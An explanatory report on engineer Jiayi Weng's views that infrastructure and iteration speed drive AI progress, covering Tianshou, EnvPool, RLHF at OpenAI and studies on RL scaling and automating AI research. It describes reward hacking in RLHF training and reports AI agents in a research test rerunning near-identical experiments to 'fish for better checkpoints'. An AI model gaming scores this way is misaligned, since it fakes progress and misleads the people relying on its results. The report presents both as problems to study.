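# Jiayi Weng's views on AI progress and infrastructure as the bottleneck

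## The reinforcement learning systems Jiayi Weng built

Jiayi Weng (翁家翌) is a software engineer who builds the programs that run reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system acts, receives a score called the reward, and adjusts to score higher next time. He created Tianshou, an open-source library of RL algorithms, and co-created EnvPool, which runs many copies of a game or simulator at once. In July 2022 he joined OpenAI, which released ChatGPT that November. He has concluded from this work that AI progress depends less on new algorithms than on infrastructure, meaning the software that runs training, sampling, evaluation and data handling across many processors.

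### Career, credits and sources

Weng earned a bachelor's degree at Tsinghua University and a master's at Carnegie Mellon. From 2018 to 2020 he worked on RL at Tsinghua with Hang Su and Jun Zhu, and their system won a single-player track of the 2018 VizDoom competition, in which programs play the shooting game Doom. He spent the summer of 2021 at Sea AI Lab in Singapore, where EnvPool began. He never considered a PhD because he thinks it is a waste of time for anyone going into industry.

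According to his November 2025 CV, Weng was sixth author on the first ChatGPT, wrote RL infrastructure for GPT-4 and led the post-training infrastructure for GPT-4o. Post-training is the training a language model receives after it has learned to predict text. He also worked on post-training infrastructure for GPT-5 and for the o-series, OpenAI's reasoning models, which are trained with large-scale RL to work through a problem before they answer.

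Weng says the list is so long because he set out to get his name onto the OpenAI blog as often as possible. He thought building infrastructure would achieve this, because every team training a model with RL would use it. The credits are therefore good evidence that these models used his software, but weak evidence about who came up with the ideas in them. He also says that anyone with his context, meaning the information he has at hand while working, could take over his job.

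It is unclear whether he still works at OpenAI. GitHub profile data collected by ecosyste.ms in June 2025 lists OpenAI as his employer, as did his CV in November 2025. *Jiayi Weng* (2026), a note dated 10 May 2026, describes him as "former OpenAI" without citing a source. In his disclaimer on an essay published the same month, he describes the views as personal and does not name a company.

That essay, *Learning Beyond Gradients*, is one of the two fullest statements of his opinions. Weng wrote it himself, though Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (a language model that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps), wrote the experiment reports in its appendix. The other is a two-hour interview in Chinese with the WhynotTV podcast, recorded in 2025 and released in January 2026. The interview needs more care because the English version, WhynotTV Podcast's *Jiayi Weng on OpenAI & AI Infrastructure*,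 is an unofficial transcript that a listener made with speech recognition software and only partly corrected. It is garbled, often using "stack" where the sense calls for "iterate". Judging by the timestamps in the Chinese show notes, WhynotTV Podcast's *翁家翌*, it also starts about an hour in and so omits his account of how Tianshou came about. A hand-written summary by another infrastructure engineer, *Insights from the Jiayi Weng Interview* (2026), agrees with the transcript on context and infrastructure. It doesn't cover reward hacking or the timing of RL systems, so this report relies on the machine transcript alone for those two subjects.

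### Tianshou and the reinforcement learning loop

The Atari game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball into a wall of bricks, is an example of an RL environment. At each step, the game supplies an observation (the screen image), the system picks an action (move left or right), and the game returns a reward (points for a broken brick) and the next image. The policy, usually a neural network, is the function that turns observations into actions. An RL algorithm uses the record of these steps to update the policy, then the loop repeats with the new policy.

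Every RL experiment needs this loop, and before Tianshou many researchers wrote their own. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Tianshou*, attributed this to problems with the existing libraries. Some hid settings that researchers would want to change, and others supported large distributed runs but had code that was hard to debug. Tianshou splits the loop into parts that any algorithm can share. A collector runs the policy in the environment, a replay buffer stores the resulting steps, and an update function uses them to adjust the policy. These parts work for on-policy algorithms, which learn only from the current policy's recent behaviour; off-policy algorithms, which reuse older data; and offline learning, which uses a fixed data set. The library came with more than 20 algorithms.

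Weng and colleagues tested eight of Tianshou's algorithms on nine tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which simple bodies learn to walk or run, with ten random seeds for each experiment. Tianshou's versions scored 15% higher on average than reference implementations. The team had kept the core algorithms unchanged and applied known tricks from one algorithm to similar ones, so the gain came from implementation. The result is small and was measured by the library's own developers, but it is an early example of the kind of gain that would shape Weng's later opinions.

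Tianshou could run many environments in parallel, but it did not spread the training of the network over many graphics processors (GPUs), because it was designed for small and medium-sized research. Weng and Huayu Chen contributed equally to the Tianshou paper, and Haosheng Zou had written an early version of the library.

### EnvPool

EnvPool speeds up the environment part of the loop. The usual method in 2022 was to run each copy of a game in its own Python process and wait for all of them to finish a step. This wasted time because Python is slow at this kind of work and every copy had to wait for the slowest one.

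*EnvPool* (Weng, Lin and colleagues, 2022) moved the work into C++ and split the step into two calls, "send" and "recv". "Send" puts a batch of actions in a queue and returns immediately. A fixed set of threads takes actions from the queue, advances the matching games, and writes the results into blocks of memory reserved in advance. "Recv" returns a block as soon as it is full. If a block holds fewer results (M) than there are games (N), the policy can process the first M results while the other games finish in the background. If M equals N, EnvPool behaves like an ordinary synchronous system.

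Weng and his co-authors measured raw speed by sending random actions, without running a neural network. The table gives frames per second for the Atari game Pong and physics steps per second for MuJoCo's four-legged Ant. Sample Factory was the fastest general-purpose alternative they knew of.

| Machine | Task | Python processes | Sample Factory | EnvPool (best mode) | Gain over Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
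| Laptop, 12 cores | Atari | 15,863 | 28,216 | 49,439 | 3.1× |
| | MuJoCo | 36,586 | 62,510 | 105,126 | 2.9× |
| Workstation, 32 cores | Atari | 47,699 | 138,847 | 200,428 | 4.2× |
| | MuJoCo | 105,432 | 309,264 | 582,446 | 5.5× |
| DGX-A100 server, 256 cores | Atari | 71,943 | 707,494 | 1,069,922 | 14.9× |
| | MuJoCo | 163,656 | 1,573,262 | 3,134,287 | 19.2× |

EnvPool's figure of a million frames per second counts four frames for every decision, so it means roughly 270,000 decisions per second. Its lead over Sample Factory on the big server depends on running asynchronously, without waiting for the slowest environments. In synchronous mode, EnvPool reached only 427,851 Atari frames per second on that server.

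A full training run speeds up less, because the network still has to choose actions and learn. On Breakout with eight parallel games, training took 200 minutes with a plain loop that ran the games one after another and about 73 with EnvPool in synchronous mode. The policy needed no more game experience than before. The paper's demonstration of learning Pong or Ant in five minutes on a laptop also relied on settings retuned for 64 parallel games, and those runs used experience less efficiently. Someone also has to translate any environment written in Python into C++ before EnvPool can run it.

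Weng and Min Lin designed and wrote the core of EnvPool, and Lin and Zhongwen Xu led the project. Weng was still maintaining it in his spare time in 2026, when he had a coding agent write rule-based players as a lightweight way to check that EnvPool's games worked correctly.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

At OpenAI, Weng joined the reinforcement learning team under John Schulman. Schulman was first author of the 2017 paper on proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm the team was using. Weng says the team originally wanted to build a successor to WebGPT, a model that browsed the web. GPT-3.5 was not good enough at using tools, so they decided to get conversation right first, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

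A conversation has no built-in score, so RLHF has to create one. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and the team trains a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. Training then works much as it does in a game. The language model samples an answer to a prompt one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The reward model takes the prompt and answer and returns a numerical score, and PPO adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

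PPO's particular contribution is to limit how far each update goes. For every token it computes a ratio *r*, the probability under the updated model divided by the probability under the model that wrote the answer. It also estimates an advantage *A*, how much better the result was than expected. It then maximizes the average of

min( *r* × *A*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A* )

where "clip" holds *r* inside the stated band. With ε at 0.1, the value in EnvPool's Breakout runs, a token that had a probability of 0.20 and led to a good result earns nothing extra for rising above 0.22. The limit matters because the data came from the old model, and says less and less about the new one as the two drift apart.

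During training, the team saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and must eventually choose one. Weng said this choice was the main difficulty of RLHF in 2022, because nobody knew what good performance should look like. The reward model's score climbs and then flattens out, but he said the real quality of the answers rises at first and then slowly drops. He called this reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better.

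A reward model is an estimate of what people like, fitted to a limited set of answers. Early in training, the answers it scores higher are better. Later, the language model starts producing answers that the reward model scores too highly, such as (hypothetically) long and confident ones, and PPO reinforces those just as strongly. The score can't be used to detect this problem because the score itself is wrong.

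The team therefore needed another way to rank checkpoints. They built a set of automatic tests on sampled answers, but the results changed from run to run. Weng seems to have treated the tests more as a minimum standard than as a ranking, though the transcript is muddled here. In the end, he told WhynotTV Podcast, people loaded the models, talked to them for a while, brought in more colleagues and voted. When the host remarked that they were still using human feedback to evaluate RLHF, Weng agreed and said there had been no other way at the time. One advantage of voting over the reward model is that people judge the answers the current model gives, including kinds of answer that were absent from the reward model's training data. Weng gave no figures for any of this, and the account is one engineer's recollection about three years later.

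### Where the time goes

Weng's experience with games did not carry over directly to language models. In a toy task, he explained, the environment is the bottleneck, because the network is small and choosing an action and training are quick. With a language model, the environment is just a prompt, which takes perhaps a few seconds to supply. Sampling the answers and training the model can take hundreds of seconds, or thousands if GPUs are scarce.

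If the environment takes up a share *f* of each round and someone makes it *s* times faster, the round shrinks to (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s* of its old length. EnvPool saved 127 of 200 minutes in the Breakout run, so if nothing else changed, the environment must have taken up at least about 64% of the original time.

A round of language-model RL might take 3 seconds to supply the prompts, 400 to sample and score the answers, and 600 to train, for a total of 1,003 seconds. These figures are made up but within the range Weng gave. An environment 15 times faster, about EnvPool's best gain on Atari, would cut the 3 seconds to 0.2 and the total to 1,000.2, a saving of less than 0.3%. Even an environment that took no time would save only 3 seconds, while cutting the sampling and scoring time by 20% would save 80.

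The engineering effort therefore shifts to the model, including sampling from it quickly, using more GPUs and storing more data. OpenAI described similar work in a 2026 job advertisement for its RL training team, which warned applicants of inference bottlenecks (inference is the running of a trained model, as in sampling), numerical problems and hardware failures. Weng's contrast best fits a chatbot that answers a single prompt. An agent that has to run programs or browse websites between steps may again have to wait for its environment, and according to *Insights from the Jiayi Weng Interview*, Weng regards trial and error as very costly for agents.

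*TorchRL* (2023), the paper introducing a competing library, described Tianshou as popular and named nine other once-popular libraries that were no longer actively maintained. By then, Weng had moved on. When the podcast host complained that academic RL overfits to Atari and MuJoCo while industry does not care about those scores, Weng agreed and said he had realized this in August 2022, a month after joining OpenAI. Tianshou was still aimed at "toy benchmarks", so he gradually stopped developing it and put the time into OpenAI's internal RL infrastructure.

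## The argument that infrastructure sets the pace of AI progress

Weng's general argument about AI progress comes from three years of building software that other people at OpenAI used to test their ideas. He told WhynotTV Podcast that "the idea is very cheap" and that what counts is how many ideas a team can properly test in a given time. The argument has four steps:

1. Ideas are cheap. A researcher can get them from a conversation, write a long list alone, or have a language model produce them.
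2. An idea contributes nothing until someone tests it.
3. Bugs in the infrastructure make tests misleading, so a good idea can look bad and a bad one can look good.
4. A team's progress therefore depends on its iteration speed, the number of valid experiments it completes in a given time.

The interview's host suggested that all infrastructure has bugs, that whoever fixes the most trains the best model, and that this might be why Meta's Llama models could not match GPT. Weng replied that he didn't know but would guess so. He was firmer about post-training, where he said the bottleneck is infrastructure throughput, meaning how many bugs a team can fix and how many times it can correctly iterate. When the host asked whether this mattered more than the algorithm or the environment, Weng said yes, and added that a team that fixed all its bugs might not even need to change the algorithm. He also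 said that no one can be sure of having fixed every bug, so nobody can check this claim directly.

Weng thinks some people have better ideas than others. He singled out "Alec", presumably Alec Radford, who led the work on GPT-1, as someone whose thinking is more valuable than an ordinary PhD's. But he believes the labs already have such people, and that anyone who works in the field for long enough develops some judgement. He thinks the labs have a greater shortage of infrastructure engineers. He quoted a colleague with a PhD in RL as saying that it is harder to teach a researcher engineering than to teach an engineer research. This is one person's impression, and the engineers OpenAI hires are not typical.

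### A model of the argument

Weng's team adopted its emphasis on iteration after three colleagues arrived from Google. The host summed up this approach as forgetting about genius ideas and improving the infrastructure until the team could iterate 300 times a week instead of 30. Weng answered "almost". The numbers are the host's illustration and don't come from a published count of OpenAI's experiments.

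A simple model, which is not Weng's, shows what such a change could be worth. Suppose a team runs *n* tests of different ideas, a share *p* of the ideas are good, and a good idea has a chance *q* of passing its test. Bugs lower *q*. If the tests are independent, the chance of finding at least one good idea is

1 − (1 − *pq*)^*n*

| Tests (*n*) | Good ideas (*p*) | Chance that a good idea passes (*q*) | Chance of at least one success |
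|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1% | 100% | 26% |
| 300 | 1% | 100% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 50% | 78% |
| 30 | 10% | 100% | 96% |

The first three rows support Weng. With ten times as many tests, a team goes from probably failing to probably succeeding, and bugs that hide half the good ideas undo part of the gain. The last row is a problem for his argument, because a team with ten times the share of good ideas does just as well with 30 tests. When *p* is small, the formula is close to 1 − e^(−*npq*), so doubling *n*, *p* or *q* has about the same effect. The argument therefore also needs the premise that *n* and *q* are easier to raise than *p*.

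That premise is plausible for a lab like OpenAI, because one improvement to shared software speeds up every researcher's tests, while good judgement takes each person years to acquire. But *p* also depends on what the team is trying to do, and according to *Insights from the Jiayi Weng Interview*, Weng thinks direction matters most in building a good model. His claim that ideas are easy to come up with makes most sense for the many small choices a team makes after someone has set the right direction.

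The formula also leaves out bad ideas that pass. Suppose 1% of ideas are good and all of those pass, but each bad idea has a 5% chance of passing through luck or a bug. Out of 300 tests, about 3 good ideas and 15 bad ones will pass, so five in six apparent successes are wrong. Running 3,000 tests gives the same proportion. More reliable tests would lower that proportion, which is a good reason for Weng to insist on correctness as well as speed, but better ideas would lower it too.

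The formula also leaves out learning. *You can't skip exploration*, an essay about research in general, divides research output into three factors: throughput, the quality of the experiments chosen, and how much general insight the researcher gets from each one. Throughput corresponds to *n* and experiment quality roughly to *p*, but insight has no equivalent in the formula, which treats tests as independent of each other. In practice, a failed test often suggests a better next one, so running ten tests one after another can be more useful than running ten at once. This supports Weng's emphasis on iterating quickly, but only if someone studies the results.

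### Large organisations, DeepSeek and OpenAI's rebuild

Weng used the same argument to explain why companies slow down as they grow. He was roughly OpenAI's 280th employee, and the host put the headcount at more than 3,000 by the time of the interview. A startup has a small codebase, little need for coordination and a single use case. OpenAI's infrastructure has to serve many use cases, so its engineers must keep compromising between them.

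The people writing the code also have different context. An engineer who takes over code without knowing why it was written that way will make changes that don't fit, and over time both the code and the organisation become bloated. Weng considers this harder to avoid than a decline in staff quality. He said it helps if decisions reach the bottom of the company and results reach the top without distortion. For example, Sam Altman, the chief executive, used to have a research assistant to help him follow the company's latest research. Weng also thinks an AI with unlimited context could solve the problem, and might one day be the CEO.

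Weng said competition from other labs had little effect on daily work at OpenAI, and that the company had long since stopped doing anything specifically for LMSys, a leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two chatbot answers. But he said that claims on Twitter by DeepSeek, the Chinese lab that released the R1 reasoning model in January 2025, about its speed had alarmed many people at OpenAI, which was iterating a little more slowly. He offered no other evidence of DeepSeek's speed.

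OpenAI was rebuilding its infrastructure partly in response. The existing version was more than three years old and had a lot of technical debt (old shortcuts and design decisions that make later changes harder). Weng's team wanted to start again with a small, clean architecture that reflected what they had learned, so that researchers could iterate faster, often by changing only a setting. He expects engineers to replace every generation of infrastructure this way.

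When the host asked whether OpenAI had the best iteration speed in the world, Weng said "definitely not" and that a team that left to found a startup would be much faster. This is awkward for his argument, because if iteration speed alone set the pace, small startups should regularly overtake OpenAI. Weng called it a trade-off, and the host pointed out that a startup would struggle to match OpenAI in other ways, such as feedback from users. But if such advantages can outweigh slower iteration, iteration speed is only one of several things that set the pace.

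### An engineering fix that replaced several algorithms

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the best published support for Weng's remark about algorithms. Min Lin, one of the co-authors, wrote the core of EnvPool with Weng. The paper studies a common failure in which a language model improves for a while during RL and then collapses.

RL systems usually run two copies of the model, one in a program that samples answers quickly and one in a program that computes the updates. Both copies have the same weights and should give every token the same probability, but the programs round numbers differently, so the updates rely on answers from what is in effect a slightly different model. The errors build up over a long answer. If the two copies' probabilities differed by 0.1% in the same direction on each of 1,000 tokens, their probabilities for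 the whole answer would differ by a factor of 2.7.

Other researchers had treated this as an algorithmic problem and added corrections that reweight or discard answers on which the two programs disagree. Qi and colleagues changed the number format instead. Most labs train in BF16, a 16-bit format that covers a huge range of values coarsely. The next number it can represent above 1 is about 1.0078. FP16 also uses 16 bits but covers a smaller range more finely, so its next number above 1 is about 1.0010. Switching to FP16 takes a few lines of code, and it made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller.

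They compared methods on 1,460 maths problems that a small model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound training method should get close to 100%. They ran each method in two software frameworks, VeRL and Oat. In BF16, the standard algorithm, GRPO, peaked at 73% in one framework and 84% in the other before collapsing. The best correction stayed stable but learned slowly and reached 95%. In FP16, training reached 99%, and the differences between algorithms almost disappeared. Even a basic policy gradient method in FP16 beat every corrected algorithm in BF16. On AIME 2024, a maths competition outside the training problems, the model trained in FP16 scored 39%, compared with 34% for the best correction.

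The effect also appeared with a 14-billion-parameter model, a 30-billion-parameter model of a different design and a model from another family. Frontier models are much larger, and Qi and colleagues warn that FP16's limited range could cause problems at that scale. BF16 was a deliberate choice that works well in pre-training, so it was not exactly a bug. The researchers did find and fix a bug in VeRL's version of GRPO, which fits the host's view that all infrastructure has bugs.

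This is close to what Weng described, where the choice of algorithm barely mattered after an engineering fix. It is weaker evidence that good ideas are easy to come by, because several capable teams had worked on the same instability and produced slower or less effective corrections. Few people suspected the number format, though switching to FP16 was quick to test once someone did.

New algorithms can still bring large gains when the infrastructure works. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* gives the example of Muon, a new optimizer (the rule that turns error signals into changes to a network's weights). In October 2024, Muon cut the record time in the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard, by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. However, the contest involves pre-training, and Weng was talking about post-training.

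### How much the choice of experiment matters

AI agents can show what happens when a researcher can run plenty of experiments but may lack good ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by the research group Epoch AI, which gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a post-training method. The benchmark was self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO came from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

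Neither model came close to matching SDPO's gain. Sol's method, which seems to have copied earlier work, achieved 35% of that gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after adjusting for its slower training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. When they got stuck, both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Reruns like these produce false successes, so counting experiments would have overstated the progress.

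A follow-up gives Weng more support. Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training still failed to match its results. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with a partial reimplementation, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas remains a bottleneck, along with having them. The test covered only one discovery, so it can't show which bottleneck is usually tighter. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* discusses two separate case studies in which agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers whose questions they were answering rejected both results.

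*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated the choice of experiments from the engineering. In each of eight AI research tasks, the model under test could only propose experiments and interpret the results. The same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, did all the programming, and every attempt had up to 40 hours on one H100 GPU. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task served as the baseline. A score of 2 means the model matched the baseline result in half the computing time.

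Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, about thirty times OpenAI o1's score of 0.07. The uncertainty is large, but the 95% interval for Opus 5.5 (1.15 to 4.37) is far above o1's upper limit of 0.14. With the same coder and hardware, choosing better experiments helped as much as many times more computing time. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that only infrastructure matters.

Jaffe and Sherburn also let Opus 4.8 do both jobs itself. It completed about three times as many training runs within the same limit on computing time, but scored 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it had a separate coder. The comparison isn't perfect, because Opus checked its results against the scoring system only half as often when it did both jobs. Still, the number of runs alone was a poor guide to progress.

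Other results from the same experiment support Weng's view. The best human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run with a different random seed. The experts were making their tests more reliable, much as Weng recommends. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the AI systems' final submissions and found none with a newly invented component. The human submissions had none either. Most of the stronger submissions combined known techniques, so good results on these tasks came from choosing well among existing ideas.

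TasteVal's tasks suit fast iteration unusually well because each has a clear score that usually takes under ten minutes to compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the two models they tested performed about half as well, though the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. The tasks also give researchers the problem to solve, so they don't measure whether a researcher can pick one worth solving.

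Language models do make ideas plentiful. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 90,000 research proposals that six models wrote from literature available in 2025, and compared them with papers that human researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the field but did much worse on concrete approaches and expected success. Matching later papers is an imperfect test, because nobody may have tried a good proposal. But a large supply of weak proposals raises the number of ideas to test without raising *p*.

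This may be changing quickly. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the best models' efficiency at choosing experiments has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that continues, good choices will also become easy to make, and the first step of Weng's argument will be more convincing than it was when he gave the interview.

### Computing power as the limit

Tests also need processors. Suppose a team has 10,000 GPU-hours a week, each test takes 50, and crashes and bugs waste 40% of the total. The team completes 120 valid tests. Perfectly reliable infrastructure would raise this to 200, and faster software could raise it further by reducing the GPU-hours each test needs. But if an idea can only be judged in a large run that takes 5,000 GPU-hours, the team can test at most two ideas a week, even with no waste. It has to choose ideas carefully or buy more GPUs.

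*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists computing power for experiments as one of several possible bottlenecks, alongside human labour, data and the computing power for training and running models. How much a shortage of computing power for experiments would limit progress depends on whether labour can substitute for it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this from data on AI companies and got opposite results from two models. In their baseline model, labour and computing power are strong substitutes, so more or better researchers could make up for scarce GPUs. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, the two became strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution near zero, which means extra research effort would achieve little without more computing power.

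Weng's argument fits the first case better, because it assumes that a team can keep running more useful tests by improving its software. In the second case, software still matters for making use of every GPU, and Weng named using more GPUs as a continuing challenge for RL infrastructure. But better software would stop helping once the GPUs were busy with valid experiments. Whitfill and Wu's estimates do not settle which case applies, because their data were limited, especially on wages and on how much computing power companies devote to research.

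## Scaling reinforcement learning, AGI and the automation of AI research

In 2025, Weng thought OpenAI could still gain a lot from the RL methods it already had. When the host of WhynotTV Podcast asked what breakthroughs the next five to ten years would need, he said that RL was "not fully scaled up" and that researchers should see how much it improved before deciding what else to do. The host put this more strongly, saying researchers should first exhaust current methods and computing power, and Weng agreed. According to *Insights from the Jiayi Weng Interview*, he blamed infrastructure bugs for the incomplete scaling. He also thought new paradigms were possible in both pre-training and RL, and in 2026 he proposed one in which agents learn by editing code.

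### How far existing methods can scale

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how RL improves with computing power. They mostly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems with known answers. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a checker such as a known answer or a unit test supplies the reward. Every 100 training steps, they had the model answer 1,000 held-out problems 16 times each and recorded the share it got right. They then fitted this curve to the results:

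*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid / *C*)^*B*)

Here *R* is the share of correct answers after *C* GPU-hours, *R*₀ is the share at the start and *A* is the ceiling that training approaches. *C*mid is the number of GPU-hours needed to achieve half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. With *B* at 2, about the value for the paper's best recipe, training achieves 90% of the possible gain at three times *C*mid and 99% at ten times, after which any sizeable gain requires a higher ceiling.

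The team started from a standard recipe and changed one choice at a time, in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. They combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed each choice individually in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours.

| Change | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Computing the model's final layer in 32-bit precision | Raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Replacing the DAPO loss with CISPO or GSPO | Raised the ceiling by a large margin |
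| Larger batches | Raised the ceiling, but slowed early progress |
| Longer answers (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | Raised the ceiling, but slowed early progress |
| A larger model | Raised the ceiling, and beat the small model with a sixth of its RL computing power |
| Sampling continuously while the model trains | Saved computing power by reducing idle time |
| Different ways of averaging the loss or normalizing advantages | Mostly affected computing power |

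The loss is the formula that training minimizes. DAPO, like PPO, stops learning from a token once its probability has moved too far in the rewarded direction, while CISPO keeps learning from it but caps that token's weight.

These results support Weng's view that RL had room to grow. Performance kept improving throughout a 100,000 GPU-hour ScaleRL run, and a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second. Khatri and colleagues also note that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much computing power for RL as for pre-training. Matching the pre-training amount would have taken about 27 times as much computing power for RL.

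The precision fix supports Weng's emphasis on bugs, since it addresses the same mismatch between the sampling and training programs that Qi and colleagues reduced by switching to FP16. ScaleRL also combines existing methods without adding a new algorithm. Once everything else was in place, going back to DAPO left the ceiling about the same, though the model learned more slowly. This is close to Weng's claim that a team that fixed all its bugs might not need to change the algorithm.

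But every recipe had a performance ceiling, so a lab can't keep improving results just by adding GPUs to the same setup. Short tests can also mislead, because small batches looked better early on but ended up worse. Fitting a curve helps, but it takes long runs. At 16,000 GPU-hours per test, the host's example of 300 iterations a week would need about 29,000 GPUs running nonstop.

The study tested models on maths and some code, using held-out problems similar to the training ones. Three repeats of ScaleRL suggested an error of about 0.02 in the ceiling, so the gain from the precision fix is much larger than that error. The fix made little difference in the finished recipe on the 8-billion-parameter model, but it still helped a larger one.

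### Training agents

Weng said that training an agent with RL is the same in nature as other post-training, except that it has more steps in the middle and the environment changes more. Unlike a chatbot that answers a single prompt, a coding agent might read a file, change it, run a test and read the error message before it tries again. Each action changes what the agent sees next, and it perhaps gets one score at the end.

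The difference is how long trial and error takes. As a hypothetical example, if each round of sampling, scoring and training takes ten minutes, a team can complete 144 rounds a day. If the agent needs six hours to find out whether it succeeded, the team can complete four. Running more agents in parallel gives the team more data per round but does not shorten the wait. A single score after hundreds of actions also gives little indication of which ones helped.

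Weng used the example of his own job, where testing a change to AI infrastructure takes a lot of time and money because some errors only appear in a large training run. So agents may pose the same kind of problem as chatbots and still be much harder to train. Khatri and colleagues left multi-turn agents for future work, so their smooth curves don't show how well RL scales for those agents.

### McGrew and Tworek on what is missing

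Two of Weng's former colleagues disagree about whether scaling and refining current methods will produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of what people can. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, thinks the main ideas for AGI already exist. In *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, a 2025 interview with Sequoia Capital, he named the transformer (the neural network design behind language models), large-scale pre-training, and reasoning. He expects no other fundamental idea to emerge by 2035, though he said he hoped he was wrong.

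His argument comes from OpenAI's history. After training GPT-3 in 2020, the company's researchers could already see that they needed more pre-training, models that handled images and used computers, and more computation when answering. Carrying out those plans took years. For example, the team knew while training o1 that a reasoning model should use tools, but needed another six months to release one that did. McGrew still expected progress in reasoning to slow once labs had used up the easy improvements.

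Jerry Tworek worked on o1 and o3 and left OpenAI in January 2026. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*, he said models have no good way to update their knowledge after a failure, and that he would not call a system AGI until it could get itself unstuck. He thinks AGI will require continual learning, in which a model keeps learning as it works, but The Decoder reports that he believes AGI could arrive by 2029. The Decoder also reports that his new company, Core Automation, is developing learning algorithms to go beyond pre-training and RL.

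RL learns from mistakes during training, but it has trouble with problems that the model always fails. The basic algorithm in the scaling study samples 16 answers to a problem and compares each reward with the group's average. If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. If each answer has a 1% chance of being right, about 15% of groups will contain a success. At 0.01%, only about one group in 600 will. More computing power eventually finds these rare successes, but the amount needed rises steeply as they become rarer.

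Easier practice problems or rewards for partial progress could help with this, and McGrew could fairly call them refinements of existing ideas. But Tworek's complaint is mostly that models can't keep learning after release, which these changes would not fix. He and McGrew mainly disagree about whether fixing it requires a new fundamental idea.

Weng's advice to push current methods further fits McGrew's view, but Weng was more open to new paradigms. When the host asked whether pre-training followed by RL could reach AGI, Weng gave his definition of AGI and did not answer directly.

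### Weng's definition of AGI and the Strawberry episode

Weng joked that if you asked 15 people at OpenAI to define AGI, you might get 20 definitions. His own definition had been a system that can complete 80% or 90% of the tasks he considers meaningful. He said in 2025 that AI had not reached this point, because he still didn't trust it to change his infrastructure code directly.

His two reasons were that infrastructure code of this kind makes up almost none of a model's training data and that feedback on it is too slow and expensive. According to *Insights from the Jiayi Weng Interview*, he also thought AI's biggest short-term disadvantage was context, because a model inside a company has access to much less information than an employee does. A lab could reduce the lack of training data and context by giving a model its private code and documents, but tests would still be slow and expensive.

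His definition depends on which tasks a person finds meaningful, so his example doesn't quite match it. A system could fail at infrastructure code and still do 90% of those tasks, unless infrastructure makes up a large share of them. All tasks also have equal weight in the definition. If the remaining 10% included deciding what to build or fixing the training system, people would still control the pace of the work.

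Weng concluded from OpenAI's internal use of o1 that people overreact to new technology and that change is very slow. Before the model's release, staff used it under the name Strawberry. Some thought it would take over Weng's job, or that they could write messy code and have Strawberry clean it up later. After a year or two, he said, the messy code was still there.

That was a fair description of 2025, but agents have since taken over some of this work. Fortune (2026) reported in September that several OpenAI teams had stopped holding office hours to help researchers with technical problems because agents now handled much of the troubleshooting.

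### Which jobs AI replaces first

The host suggested that AI might replace OpenAI's researchers before its other staff. Weng agreed and added that infrastructure engineers would come next. He gave no dates, but thought sales would take longer because persuading a customer to pay may still depend on human contact.

He put researchers first because he thinks their work needs less context than infrastructure engineering. He thinks ideas are easy to come by, and that many experiments only require someone to write a loop, set up the data and run it. This argument applies better to researchers who run routine experiments than to the few people whose judgement Weng singled out as unusually valuable.

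OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides some evidence from his own workplace. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents finished research tasks without human help:

| Task | Earlier estimate | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Work that would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
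| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79% (August–October) |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | – | 25% (August–October) |

The last two figures support Weng's belief that infrastructure code is hard to automate. Monitoring is repetitive and gives quick feedback, while code that serves models is closer to the specialized work he described. But monitoring is also part of running infrastructure, so agents are taking over some of an infrastructure engineer's job as well as a researcher's.

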